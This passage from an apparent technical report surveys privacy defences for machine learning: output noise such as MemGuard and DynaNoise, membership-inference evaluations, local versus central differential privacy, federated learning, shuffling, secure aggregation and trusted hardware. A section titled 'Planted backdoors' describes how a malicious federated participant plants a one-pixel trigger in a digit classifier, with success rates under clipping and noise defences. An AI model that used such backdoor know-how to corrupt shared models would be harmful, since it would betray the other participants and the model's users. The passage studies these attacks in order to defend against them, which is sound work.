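MemGuard, introduced in 2019, returns the model's scores with added noise. It chooses the noise separately for each query to fool a classifier used to recognise training records. The noise never changes which label has the highest score, so the hospital's predicted labels would be exactly as accurate as before.

This also means MemGuard has no effect on attacks that use only labels. The table shows how often each attack correctly guessed membership when half the candidates were in the training data.

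| Training data | Gap attack | Score attack, no defence | Score attack, MemGuard | Label-only attack, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location records | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| US census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard appeared to reduce the score attack to guessing because its inventors had tuned that attack on models without MemGuard. Anyone who sees the scores also sees the label, so a competent attacker should never do worse than the gap attack, which needs only the label. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend checking defences against this baseline. On the Texas data, the score attack gets 50% and the gap attack gets 73.9%, which shows that MemGuard defeated one attack without removing the information about membership.

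The models in these tests were heavily overfitted, so the hospital's model might leak less. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, developed similar attacks and also found that these attacks got past most defences. Output noise with a formal guarantee sometimes changes the label, which reduces accuracy but also limits label-only attacks.

### Noise that depends on the query

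A more recent defence, DynaNoise, varies the noise according to the model's confidence. Forough and Haddadi (2025), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, reason that confident answers leak the most and so need the most noise. For each query, the service does the following:

1. Compute the probabilities of the k possible labels and their entropy H, which is high when the model is unsure.
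2. Compute a risk score R = 1 − H/ln k.
3. Add Gaussian noise with variance σ₀²(1 + λR) to the model's raw scores, where σ₀² and λ are settings.
4. Divide the noisy scores by a temperature T greater than 1 and convert them back into probabilities.

With two labels, a prediction made with 99% confidence has a risk score of 0.92, and one made with 60% confidence has a score of 0.03. The hospital could add DynaNoise to its existing model in an afternoon, and running it would take almost no extra computation.

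DynaNoise reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 78.8% to 78.1%, while reducing the success rate of an attack trained on a similar model from 63.9% to 50.5%. Results were weaker on ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where an attack that flags records with a low loss still succeeded 59.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% without the defence. Forough and Haddadi rank defences by their average improvement against six attacks minus the loss of accuracy. DynaNoise ranked first on ImageNet-10 by this score, but a real attacker would use the attack that works best.

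The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the defence. They trained their own models without DynaNoise, and two of the attacks used fixed cut-offs, such as flagging every record with a confidence above 90%. A temperature of 3 would turn a confidence of 99% into 82% and 95% into 73%, so this attack would flag neither record. An attacker who knows the temperature can reverse the scaling. In Forough and Haddadi's tests, changing the temperature reduced attack success more than changing the noise did, so much of the measured protection may disappear against an adaptive attack.

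The DynaNoise paper assumes that users rarely repeat a query. As with noisy queries, the service could reuse its first answer to a repeated query to stop attackers from averaging out the noise. It would still return labels, however, and the paper excludes label-only attacks from its claims, so DynaNoise is untested against the kind of attack that defeated MemGuard.

### How an average can hide one exposed person

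Most of these tests report an attack's success averaged over many records, which can hide a complete loss of privacy for one person. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately bad defence called "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 if it is not, and reveals nothing about anyone else.

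Suppose the hospital did this to one patient and an auditor tested an attack on 10,000 records, half of them in the training data. The attacker would be certain about her and would have to guess about the other 9,999, for an average success rate of 50.005%. Testing more records would bring the average even closer to 50%, but she would still be completely exposed. Under DP with any δ below 1, a low average would not be a defence, because the guarantee has to hold for her as well.

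Some researchers report how many members an attack detects while wrongly flagging very few non-members. This measure is more informative than average accuracy, but pooling all the records can hide the same problem. In name and shame, the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most one divided by the number of records.

Real models also expose some people much more than others. Aerni and colleagues trained 20,000 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and attacked them with LiRA, one of the strongest known membership inference attacks. For each record, LiRA compares the scores from models trained with it to the scores from models trained without it, then checks which group the target model resembles. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected about 4% of members across all the images pooled together, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most vulnerable image.

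The most exposed images had wrong labels or unusual contents, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land. In the hospital's data, the equivalent might be a patient with a mistaken diagnosis or a very rare disease. A model has to memorise such a case to get it right, because no general pattern predicts it.

Training 20,000 models for every defence would be impractical, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 records that imitated the most vulnerable ones and trained only 64 models per defence, with each planted record in half of them. On an undefended model, randomly mislabelled images gave nearly the same result as the single most vulnerable image. The 500 most vulnerable real images would have given only 63%, because vulnerability drops quickly after the first few.

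### Five defences and a badly guaranteed rival

Aerni and colleagues tested five defences on CIFAR-10, all with accuracy of at least 88%:

- **HAMP** trains the model to be less confident, then replaces its confidence scores with random ones in the same order.
- **RelaxLoss** stops the model from fitting its training data too closely by keeping the loss above a chosen level.
- **SELENA** trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model learns to imitate their predictions, using for each record only the models that did not see it.
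- **Data-free distillation** trains a model on the private images, then uses it to teach a second model with synthetic images.
- **Self-supervised learning** learns visual features without labels and then fits a simple classifier on top. Aerni and colleagues tried two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

Of the five defences, only HAMP perturbs a finished model's outputs, and none adds noise to the training records. Data-free distillation comes closest to doing so, since its second model is trained only on synthetic images. The study is therefore mainly evidence about how to test heuristic defences rather than about adding noise.

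They adapted the attack and the planted records to each defence. Against HAMP, they ignored the scores and checked whether the model labelled 18 altered copies of an image correctly. SELENA resisted ordinary mislabelled images better, so they planted mislabelled images that had near-duplicates in the data. Models trained on the mislabelled image tend to give its near-duplicate the same wrong label, and the final model learns the mistake from those models. A hospital with two records for the same patient could have this problem.

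The table shows the share of members detected at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The accuracy figures come from the models with planted records.

| Method | Accuracy | Detected in a standard test | Detected among planted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
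| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |

The new test measured between 7 and 56 times as much leakage from the five defences as the standard test did. Data-free distillation ranked best of the five in the standard test but second worst in the new one, although the second model never saw a private image. SELENA's figure is close to 50% because the near-duplicate was in the training data only half the time. When it was always there, the attack detected 99.7% of members.

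DP-SGD leaked much less than the five heuristics, even though its formal guarantee was meaningless. To reach 88.3% accuracy without outside images, Aerni and colleagues had to reduce the noise until ε exceeded 3,000, and at 91.1% ε exceeded 100 million. HAMP, the best of the heuristics, leaked about ten times as much as the noisier of these two DP-SGD models at similar accuracy. Clipping probably explains part of this result, since it limits each record's influence whatever the value of ε.

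This doesn't make DP-SGD with a huge ε safe. When Aerni and colleagues reduced the noise further to reach 91.8% accuracy, the attack detected 63.2% of the planted members, more than it detected with SELENA, which was more accurate. They attacked only finished DP-SGD models and knew of no better attack than LiRA for that purpose, so a future attack might detect more. They also tested only one dataset. Earlier experiments by Choquette-Choo and colleagues also favoured private training, however. Only private training and very strong regularisation consistently reduced leakage, and private training needed ε above 100 to match the accuracy of undefended models.

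### Distorted gradients

Several hospitals can train a shared model without pooling their records if each one sends gradients to a server. Gradients can reveal a lot about the records, so engineers have tried distorting the gradients before sending them. In *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*, Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024) tested five defences against attackers who knew about the defences and attackers who didn't.

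In the main experiment, a network learned to predict income from US census records with the sex column removed. Each batch contained 16 people of the same sex, and the attacker tried to infer that sex from the gradients. The attacker had 1,000 similar records, computed gradients from them and trained a classifier to recognise the difference. The study measures success by the attacker's advantage,

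(p − p*)/(1 − p*),

where p is the attacker's success rate and p* is the rate from always guessing the more common sex. An advantage of 0 means the gradients did not help, and 1 means the attacker was always right.

Without a defence, the advantage was 0.94. Gradient pruning, which sets the smallest 99% of the gradient's entries to zero, reduced the advantage to zero for an attacker who had trained only on complete gradients. But an attacker who had trained on gradients pruned the same way had an advantage of 0.78. This attacker still guessed correctly about 93% of the time, compared with about 98% without pruning.

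Another defence adds a small distortion designed to make an attacker's classifier guess wrong, much as MemGuard does with scores. This defence raised the adaptive attacker's advantage to 1.00, the maximum. It calculates the distortion from the sex it is meant to hide, in the same way every time, so an attacker can use the distortion to infer the sex. Sending only the sign of each gradient entry also failed against an adaptive attacker.

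Only DP-SGD brought the adaptive attacker's advantage close to zero, and it made the income predictions less accurate. At a stated ε of 96.9 per step, however, an attacker who compressed the gradients better reached an advantage of 0.82, and Li and colleagues needed 15 times as much noise to reduce this to 0.06. The attack is a harder test than membership inference because DP for single records is not designed to hide a fact shared by all 16 people in a batch. Larger batches made the attack more successful, because averaging over more people of the same sex cancelled out their other differences.

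### Testing the case for heuristics

Models trained with heuristic defences can be more accurate than models with a meaningful DP guarantee, which is the first advantage supporters cite. SELENA was 92.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, while the best published result for private training from scratch at ε = 8 is 82.5%. But SELENA offers no guarantee, so it is fairer to compare it with DP-SGD at a similar accuracy. None of the original papers behind the five defences compared its method with a DP-SGD model above 80% accuracy. At around 88%, DP-SGD leaked less than the heuristic defences even in the standard test.

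They also argue, often correctly, that real attackers are weaker than those in research papers. Aerni and colleagues gave the attacker 63 practice models trained on nearly the same data as the target, which few people trying to find out whether a neighbour was a patient could obtain. According to *OSLO* (2024), existing label-only attacks typically need many queries and detect few members when false alarms must be rare. But query limits are hard to enforce against someone with several accounts, and a better attack may later succeed on stored answers or encoded records.

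The newer tests by Forough and Haddadi are compatible with Aerni and colleagues' findings on HAMP, because the two studies used different attacks and measured their success on different kinds of records. On CIFAR-10, all six of Forough and Haddadi's attacks succeeded exactly 50% of the time against HAMP, which looks like perfect protection. However, their version of LiRA was a simple attack that used five practice models, and they pooled the results for all records, so they measured its success on typical ones. Aerni and colleagues measured how well an adaptive attack worked on unusual records, using a label-only attack against HAMP and calibrating it to each record.

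More favourable evidence comes from methods that aim noise at the records most at risk. Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project*, used LiRA to find vulnerable images in CIFAR-10, then reduced their influence during training with extra gradient noise and lower weights. They report that this cut privacy risk at least tenfold with no significant loss of accuracy. This is a sensible response to the problem of unusual patients, though a record that LiRA misses gets no extra protection. The choice of records also depends on private data, so the method has no DP guarantee.

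Noise can be a practical defense against one attack but not another. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2023) studies visual prompts, which are learned patterns of pixels that adapt an existing image model to a new task. Adding Gaussian noise to a prompt reduced membership inference with a tolerable loss of accuracy, even when the attacker knew about the noise. Hiding general facts about the training data, such as the proportion of men, took so much noise that the prompt was no longer useful.

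The strongest practical argument for MemGuard and DynaNoise is that they need no retraining. A hospital that already uses a model cannot make its weights private without retraining, and it may lack the money or the original records to do so. Adding noise to the scores could stop a casual attacker in the meantime. Before relying on it, the hospital should at least run a label-only attack on the records of its most unusual patients. If the attack succeeds, more noise on the scores will not help, because the labels would stay the same.

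## Experiments that compare local and central noise on the same task

The accuracy figures so far come from different datasets, models and privacy settings, so we can't use them to isolate the effect of where noise is added. A few studies have trained the same model on the same data several times, adding noise at a different point each time. In the best known of these studies, local noise looks surprisingly good, mainly because the study compares models at equal attack success rather than at equal ε.

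### Similar attack results at very different ε

Bernau, Grassal and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Differentially Private Deep Learning with Membership Inference*, compared noise on each training record with DP-SGD and a close relative, DP-Adam. They used five datasets:

- hospital stays in Texas, with up to 6,382 yes/no features, to predict the procedure
- shopping carts, with 600 yes/no features, to predict the customer group
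- artificial shopping carts, whose training and test records follow different patterns
- photographs of faces, to identify the person
- graphs of researchers' collaborators, to predict the field of research

The local-noise experiments applied randomised response to every yes/no feature and every possible link in a graph, and Laplace noise to every pixel. Two membership inference attacks followed. One used only the model's outputs, while the other also used its losses and gradients and assumed the attacker already knew half of the training records.

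The version published in 2021, *Comparing local and central differential privacy using membership inference attacks* by Bernau, Robl and colleagues, leaves out the graphs and the weaker attack. It scores the remaining attack by average precision, roughly the share of flagged records that were in the training data. Guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the results for shopping carts with 50 customer groups, where the attack scored 0.67 without noise.

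| Local ε per feature | Local ε per record | Attack score, local noise | Central ε | Attack score, central noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,200 | 0.58 | 88.1 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 600 | 0.54 | 1.8 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 0.53 | 1.2 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

Bernau and colleagues report that attacks fell to chance across the shopping tasks at a local ε of 60 and a central ε of 0.3 to 0.4. On the hospital stays, attacks fell to chance at a local ε of 6,382 and a central ε of 0.3 to 0.9. At similar attack scores, local and central noise gave similar accuracy on both datasets, but central noise did better on faces.

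The gap in ε is real but smaller than the hospital figures suggest. With 300 procedures, the attack scored 0.51 at both a local ε of 6,382 and a central ε of 2.1, a ratio of about 3,000. Dividing 6,382 by 0.3 instead gives about 21,000.

Models that resisted the attack completely were also poor models. Bernau and colleagues measure the exchange with a ratio,

φ = [(A₀ − A)/(A₀ − 0.5)] / [(acc₀ − acc)/(acc₀ − 1/C)],

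where A is the attack's score, acc is the model's accuracy, C is the number of classes, and the subscript 0 means without noise. When the attack falls to chance, the numerator is 1. On the hospital stays φ was then about 1.5 for both kinds of noise, so the models had lost two-thirds of their advantage over guessing. On faces φ was 1.5 for central noise and 1.1 for local noise, which means losses of two-thirds and nine-tenths.

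At central ε values of 0.3 to 0.9, the hospital and shopping models classified only 2% to 28% of their own training records correctly, so they had learned too little to leak much about those records.

Two of the five datasets, the artificial shopping carts and the graphs, add little evidence. Local noise clearly did better on some of the shopping carts, but the attack there still scored 0.97 at a central ε of 0.4, where DP limits the score to about 0.60. Members came from the training pattern and non-members from the test pattern, so the attack could tell them apart without the model and probably was not detecting membership. On the graphs, the attack did barely better than guessing even without noise, and the local guarantee protected single links rather than a researcher's whole network.

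### Why equal ε values do not mean equal protection

These results are consistent with the lower bounds for local DP, which show that local noise reduces accuracy far more than central noise at the same small ε. Bernau and colleagues never tested local noise at a small ε per record. At ε = 60, the formal bound guarantees almost no privacy, since it still holds if an attacker is wrong only about once in 10²⁶ attempts.

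The attacks probably failed simply because the model was trained on distorted records. With ε = 1 per feature, randomised response reports 27% of the features wrongly, or about 1,700 of the 6,382 in a hospital record. If the model memorises a record, it memorises the distorted version, so it responds less strongly when the attacker tries the true one.

The collector, however, sees the distorted record, and neither attack tested what it could learn from that. If two hospital stays differed in only 20 features, the collector could tell which one a report came from about 99% of the time by counting which stay matches more of those features. In the shopping data at ε = 60, it could tell two completely opposite carts apart about 89% of the time. That is much better privacy than a bound of 60 suggests, though still far from what ε = 0.4 would guarantee.

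The same ε, whether 1 or 60, gives different protection under local and central noise. A local ε limits what the collector learns from one person's report, while a central ε limits only what other people learn from the finished model. Local noise often makes the finished model more private than its ε indicates, because each noisy report is mixed with thousands of others.

Bernau and colleagues give engineers a good reason not to reject local noise just because its ε is large. If only noisy records exist, a model trained on them may resist an outsider's attacks about as well, on average, as a centrally trained model of similar accuracy. But the attacks are old, and their average scores can hide one badly exposed person. The central models also used batches of at most 128 records, a poor choice for DP-SGD, so central noise might have performed better than local noise with better tuning.

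### Noise at five points

*DP-UTIL* (Jarin and Eshete, 2021) compared the effects of adding noise to the training data, the loss function, the gradients, the trained weights and the predictions. It tested logistic regression and neural networks on CIFAR-10, COVID-19 patient records and LendingClub loans, with ε from 0.01 to 10,000. Without noise, the neural networks reached 39%, 67% and 71% accuracy, respectively. The table shows how much of its original accuracy logistic regression lost at ε = 1.

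| Where the noise went | COVID-19 (infected or not) | Loans (grade of the loan) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | about 0% | 54% |
| Loss function | 14.5% | 36.8% |
| Gradients | 12.9% | 36% |
| Finished weights | 20.1% | 66.5% (below ε = 1) |
| Predictions | about 0% | about 0% |

The COVID-19 model was 66.1% accurate without noise, so a loss of 20.1% left it at 53%, little better than a coin toss.

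The ε for noise on predictions covers only one answer, so its apparently large advantage over the other four methods is not a comparison at equal privacy. Jarin and Eshete had 30 to 40 models vote and set the noise for each vote separately, so 1,000 answers at ε = 1 have a total ε of 1,000 under simple composition. For the other four methods, ε covers any number of answers.

The first row doesn't test local DP either. Jarin and Eshete used Fukuchi and colleagues' method for logistic regression and Kang and colleagues' method for neural networks. The stated ε of both methods applies to the trained model, not to what the collector sees.

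Adding noise to the weights did badly partly because the regularisation was weak. With 25,000 loans and Λ = 0.0001, the sensitivity is 0.8, 40 times that of the hospital's diabetes model.

Jarin and Eshete also measured leakage, defined as the share of members that an attack flagged minus the share of non-members it flagged. For neural networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, leakage was 0.01 with gradient noise and 0.03 with prediction noise. Above ε = 100, it reached about 0.38 with data noise but stayed below 0.08 with gradient noise. On the loan data, many differences between methods were only a few thousandths and could easily be due to chance. Jarin and Eshete recommend gradient noise for neural networks and noise on the loss for two-class logistic regression.

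Selvarathnam, Ragel and colleagues at City, University of London (2023), in *Privacy vs Utility analysis when applying Differential Privacy on Machine Learning Classifiers*, used 100,000 Netflix users' film ratings and 200,000 shopping records, and varied ε from 0.01 to 1,000. Adding noise later in the process gave better accuracy. At low ε, neural networks were more accurate with DP-SGD than with noise on the data. Logistic regression and naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on counts and averages, were more accurate with noise on the model than on the data. The researchers plot the accuracy losses without listing the figures, but report that logistic regression on noisy ratings improved only when ε was around 1,000.

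When they evaluated data noise, Selvarathnam and colleagues added noise to the test records as well as the training records, which put the method at an unnecessary disadvantage. The accuracy they report for it therefore includes a loss from noisy queries that a hospital would avoid if it randomised only its training records.

Adding noise later also isn't always better. In *DP-UTIL*, noise on the finished weights often did worse than noise on the gradients or the loss. Sensitivity seems to predict how well a method does better than timing. A method does well if one person's data can change only a few numbers, and only slightly.

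Selvarathnam and colleagues found that Gaussian data noise became more accurate than Laplace noise at an ε of around 10. Part of this advantage may not be real, because the proof of the noise formula they give covers only ε below 1, and at δ = 10⁻⁵ the formula adds too little noise once ε exceeds about 8. At a stated ε of 1,000, the true ε would be above 21,000.

### Noise from the participants or from the server

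In federated learning, participants such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Each participant can send the server new weights instead of gradients, and the server averages them. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) compares local and central noise in this setting. In the local version, every participant runs DP-SGD before sending anything. In the central version, the server clips each participant's update and adds noise to the average.

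The local version protects single records from the server, but patients still have to trust their own hospital. The central version hides whether a whole hospital took part, but the server receives every update without noise. The two versions therefore differ in the privacy unit as well as the observer. If a hospital holds 100 records, a pure guarantee of ε = 3 per record implies only a much weaker guarantee of ε = 300 for the hospital.

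Naseri and colleagues tested membership inference with four participants. In the strongest attack, a dishonest server isolates one participant from the others and changes the model to increase its loss on a target record. If the participant has that record, its next round of training sharply reduces the loss. Randomly guessing whether the participant has the record would be right 50% of the time.

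| Data | Measure | No noise | Participants add noise (ε = 8.6) | Server adds noise (ε = 5.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | Model accuracy | 82% | 68% | 69% |
| | Attack by a participant | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| | Attack by the server | 91% | 53% | not applicable |
| Shopping records | Model accuracy | 84% | 65% | 70% |
| | Attack by a participant | 68% | 54% | 55% |
| | Attack by the server | 82% | 62% | not applicable |
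| Texas hospital stays | Model accuracy | 56% | 48% | 45% |
| | Attack by a participant | 66% | 58% | 52% |
| | Attack by the server | 71% | 59% | not applicable |

The accuracy costs are similar, but only noise from the participants defends against the server.

The server's stated ε is hard to believe. Even for a single round of training, ε = 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ would require noise on every weight with a standard deviation of about 0.8 times the clipping limit. In a network with a million weights, the length of the noise vector would be about 800 times the clipping limit, while the sum of four clipped updates would be at most four times the limit. A network trained with that much noise could hardly reach 69% accuracy on 100 classes. The attack results may still hold for the noise actually used, but its ε is probably not 5.8.

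Neither local nor central noise hid general properties of a participant's data. Naseri and colleagues trained a model to recognise gender in photographs of faces while an attacker tried to infer race from the updates. Noise added by the server at ε = 8.1 left the model 83% accurate but reduced the attack's AUC only from 0.87 to 0.85. At ε = 4.7, the model's accuracy fell to 57%. Noise added by participants to protect individual records did not help either, because many records shared the property.

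### Planted backdoors

Noise can also limit how much a malicious participant can change the model. In a backdoor attack, a participant sends an update that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever an input contains a trigger. In one of Naseri and colleagues' experiments, the attacker turned one pixel white in images of handwritten digits and labelled them all "0". Each round used 24 of the 2,400 participants, including the attacker.

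| Defence | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping updates to length 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping to length 5, with a little noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Clipping updates to length 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Participants add noise, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Participants add noise, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% |
| Server adds noise, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Server adds noise, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

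At ε = 3, noise added by the server stopped slightly more backdoors than noise added by participants and left the model much more accurate. Naseri and colleagues conclude that DP defends better than clipping alone, but this depends on the clipping limit. Clipping to length 3 worked almost as well as server noise at ε = 3 and reduced accuracy far less. Clipping alone gives no privacy guarantee, so DP makes more sense for a hospital that needs both privacy and protection against backdoors.

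Another weakness of local noise is that the server can't easily check that every participant adds it. When attackers skipped this step, their backdoors worked better than with no defence, because honest participants sent clipped, noisy updates and the attackers' unrestricted ones had more influence. With 30 attackers among 100 participants, accuracy on ordinary digits also fell from about 96% to 76%.

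### Newer attacks

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between local and central noise with stronger attacks. The obvious candidate is LiRA, which Aerni and colleagues used and which researchers widely regard as the closest practical measure of a record's vulnerability, according to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026). However, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds LiRA much less effective and reproducible under realistic conditions than earlier work suggested, so a new comparison would not necessarily find much more leakage.

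Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested noise from participants on its own in *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models*. They studied attacks by a dishonest server on image models protected by local DP and found considerable privacy risks. The noise needed to stop the attacks made the models much less accurate.

*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) tests an attack on models from a 2025 NIST challenge. Four participants had trained models to predict soybean seed colour from 125,767 gene variants, either without DP or with DP-SGD at ε = 200 or ε = 10. The attacker was the server, working with one participant who revealed which records were its own. Bertoli combined seven simple attacks with the model's loss on each record, and used the colluding participant's records to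 learn how to weight each signal. This attack ranked first in the challenge both without DP and at ε = 200. At ε = 200, it still found measurable leakage, although a single-signal version of LiRA had failed.

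## Approaching central accuracy without trusting the collector

In the 10,000-patient diabetes count, the error under local DP is about 67 times as large as under central DP, but central DP requires someone to hold the raw records. Shuffling, secure aggregation and sealed hardware all recover most of the lost accuracy without showing the collector anyone's raw data. Patients no longer have to trust the hospital, though they still have to trust something else, such as the shuffler or the hardware.

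### Shuffling the reports

In the shuffle model, each phone randomises its answer, encrypts it so that only the hospital can read it, and sends it to a shuffler. This separate service removes names and addresses, puts the reports in random order and passes them to the hospital. The hospital can therefore read the reports without knowing who sent them, and the shuffler, which handles the senders' names, can't read their answers.

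If the question is "Do you have diabetes?", the hospital learns only how many people answered "yes". Suppose all 10,000 patients use the coin-flip version of randomised response, with a local ε of ln 3 ≈ 1.1. About half of them answer at random, and the number of "yes" answers from this half alone has a standard deviation of about 35. One patient's answer changes the total by at most 1, which is hard to detect against that variation. *The Privacy Blanket of the Shuffle Model* (2019) bases its proof on these random answers and shows that shuffling strengthens the privacy of any randomiser that satisfies pure local DP.

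We can estimate the gain here. Together, the coin flips give the total a standard deviation of 43, and changing one patient's true answer moves the expected total by 0.5. Releasing the shuffled answers is therefore nearly equivalent to using the Gaussian mechanism with μ = 0.5/43 ≈ 0.012, which satisfies central DP with ε ≈ 0.03 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With only 100 patients, ε would be about 0.5.

For n reports with a local guarantee of ε₀, *Encode, Shuffle, Analyze Privacy Revisited* (2020) gives a central ε of at most a constant times

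(e^ε₀ − 1) · √(ln(1/δ)/n),

provided that ε₀ ≤ ½ ln(n/ln(1/δ)). For the coin flips, the expression equals 0.07, about twice the direct estimate. The gain of roughly √n goes back to *Amplification by Shuffling* (2018), which also explains why local noise alone doesn't provide it. Without a shuffler, the collector could publish every report with the sender's name attached, and ε₀ would be the only limit on what that reveals.

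Shuffling strengthens the privacy guarantee but doesn't make the count more accurate. To gain accuracy, patients have to add less noise and rely on the shuffler for the rest of their privacy protection. For a central guarantee of ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, each of the 10,000 patients can answer truthfully about 99.7% of the time. The count then has a standard error of about 5 patients, compared with 96 for randomised response at ε = 1 without a shuffler.

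If the hospital and the shuffler collude, patients are protected only by the local ε, which is about 5.9 in this example. A "yes" from a known patient would then raise the probability that she has diabetes from 10% to 98%. Patients also depend on one another for privacy, because a patient who always tells the truth adds no noise to hide the others.

Researchers have concentrated on these larger local values, where the count is accurate enough to be useful. *Hiding Among the Clones* (2020) improved the bound for ε₀ above 1. *Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2022) tightened the bound further and analysed the Rényi version of the guarantee, which makes it easier to add up the privacy loss over many rounds of training.

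Shuffling strengthens privacy much less for long records. At the local ε of 60 that Bernau and colleagues used for shopping carts, the formula would apply only with about 10⁵³ or more people. Better bounds reduce that number, but it still grows exponentially with ε₀. Patients could send each feature as a separate report, but the privacy losses from all the reports would add up. *Encode, Shuffle, Analyze Privacy Revisited* warns that the central guarantee can vary greatly with how a system splits information among reports.

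### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a server learn a sum without learning the numbers in it. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose Anna's value is 1, Ben's is 0, their mask is 37, and the arithmetic wraps around at 100 as a clock does at 12. Anna sends 38 and Ben sends 63. Either message on its own could come from any value, but together they add up to 101, which wraps around to the true total of 1.

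The exact total can still expose someone. A server that already knows 9,999 of the diagnoses can subtract them and learn the last one, so the phones also have to add noise. In distributed DP, each phone adds a share of the noise needed for the total.

Fukuchi and colleagues' input perturbation also split the noise among patients, but the server saw each report with only that patient's share of the noise. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total. In the earlier example, where the total noise had a standard deviation of 5, the privacy guarantee of ε at about 0.7 also holds against the server.

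This also works for training. In a batch of 500, each phone clips its own gradient to length C and adds noise with a standard deviation of σC/√500, so the sum has exactly the noise DP-SGD requires. The masks only work with whole numbers, so the phones have to round their gradients and use a discrete version of Gaussian noise. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) presents this approach for Google's federated learning on phones.

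Phones often lose their connection partway through. If Ben's phone drops out before sending anything, Anna's mask doesn't cancel and the total is useless. In the standard protocol, the phones give one another pieces of their secrets in advance, so a large enough group of the remaining phones can rebuild Ben's masks for the server to remove. But if Ben's message was only late, the server would have both the message and its masks, and could read his data. Each phone therefore adds a second mask that no other phone knows. The others help the server remove the second mask if the message arrived, or the paired masks if it didn't, but never both.

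When patients drop out, the total loses their share of the noise. If 3,000 of the 10,000 patients drop out, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 5 to 4.2 and ε rises from 0.7 to about 0.9. The hospital can plan for this by having each phone add enough noise that 7,000 phones provide the full amount. If nobody drops out, the standard deviation is then 20% higher than necessary.

Colluding patients weaken privacy in the same way, because they can tell the server how much noise they added. If half of the patients collude with the server, ε for the others rises to about 1.1. If everyone else colludes, a patient is left with only her own share of the noise, which is too small to hide her data. A dishonest server could try to simulate such collusion with thousands of fake phones, so the system needs a way to check that participants are real.

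Secure aggregation also makes it harder to catch malicious participants. The server can't see individual updates, so it can't clip them or reject suspicious ones, as it could in Naseri and colleagues' backdoor experiments. It has to rely on each phone to clip its own update correctly, or use extra cryptography to check the clipping.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that keeps a program's memory encrypted, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. In remote attestation, when a program starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of its code and signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. A patient's phone can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved program before sending a record that only that program can decrypt.

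Inside the TEE, the program can use ordinary central DP. The table compares the options for the diabetes count of 10,000 patients at ε = 1, using δ = 10⁻⁵ for shuffling and Gaussian noise.

| Method | Standard deviation of the error (patients) | What patients have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 96 | Their own phones |
| Shuffling | 5 | The shuffler not to collude with the hospital, and other patients to add noise |
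| Secure aggregation, Gaussian noise | 3.7 | Enough of the other phones to be real and honest |
| TEE, Laplace noise | 1.4 | The chip's manufacturer and the published program |
| Trusted hospital, Laplace noise | 1.4 | The hospital |

A trusted hospital that used Gaussian noise would also have an error of 3.7, so any loss of accuracy here comes from the choice of noise rather than from secure aggregation.

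Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is correct. A program that clips gradients in the wrong place will still pass attestation, so someone has to read the code. The bugs that Cebere and colleagues found in open-source libraries suggest that this review is needed in practice.

### Google's federated system

Google used TEEs for counting before it used them for training. In March 2025, *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) announced a system that finds new words people type in Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. According to InfoQ (2025), Google had previously used a local DP method for this, and the new system covers more than 900 languages.

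In October 2026, Google announced that it was also training Gboard's language models this way. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe how the system works:

1. Google publishes the training program in a public log, together with a policy that lists the programs allowed to read the data.
2. A phone checks that the policy is in the log, then encrypts its training data and uploads it.
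3. A key service, which also runs in TEEs, gives the decryption keys only to the programs in the policy.
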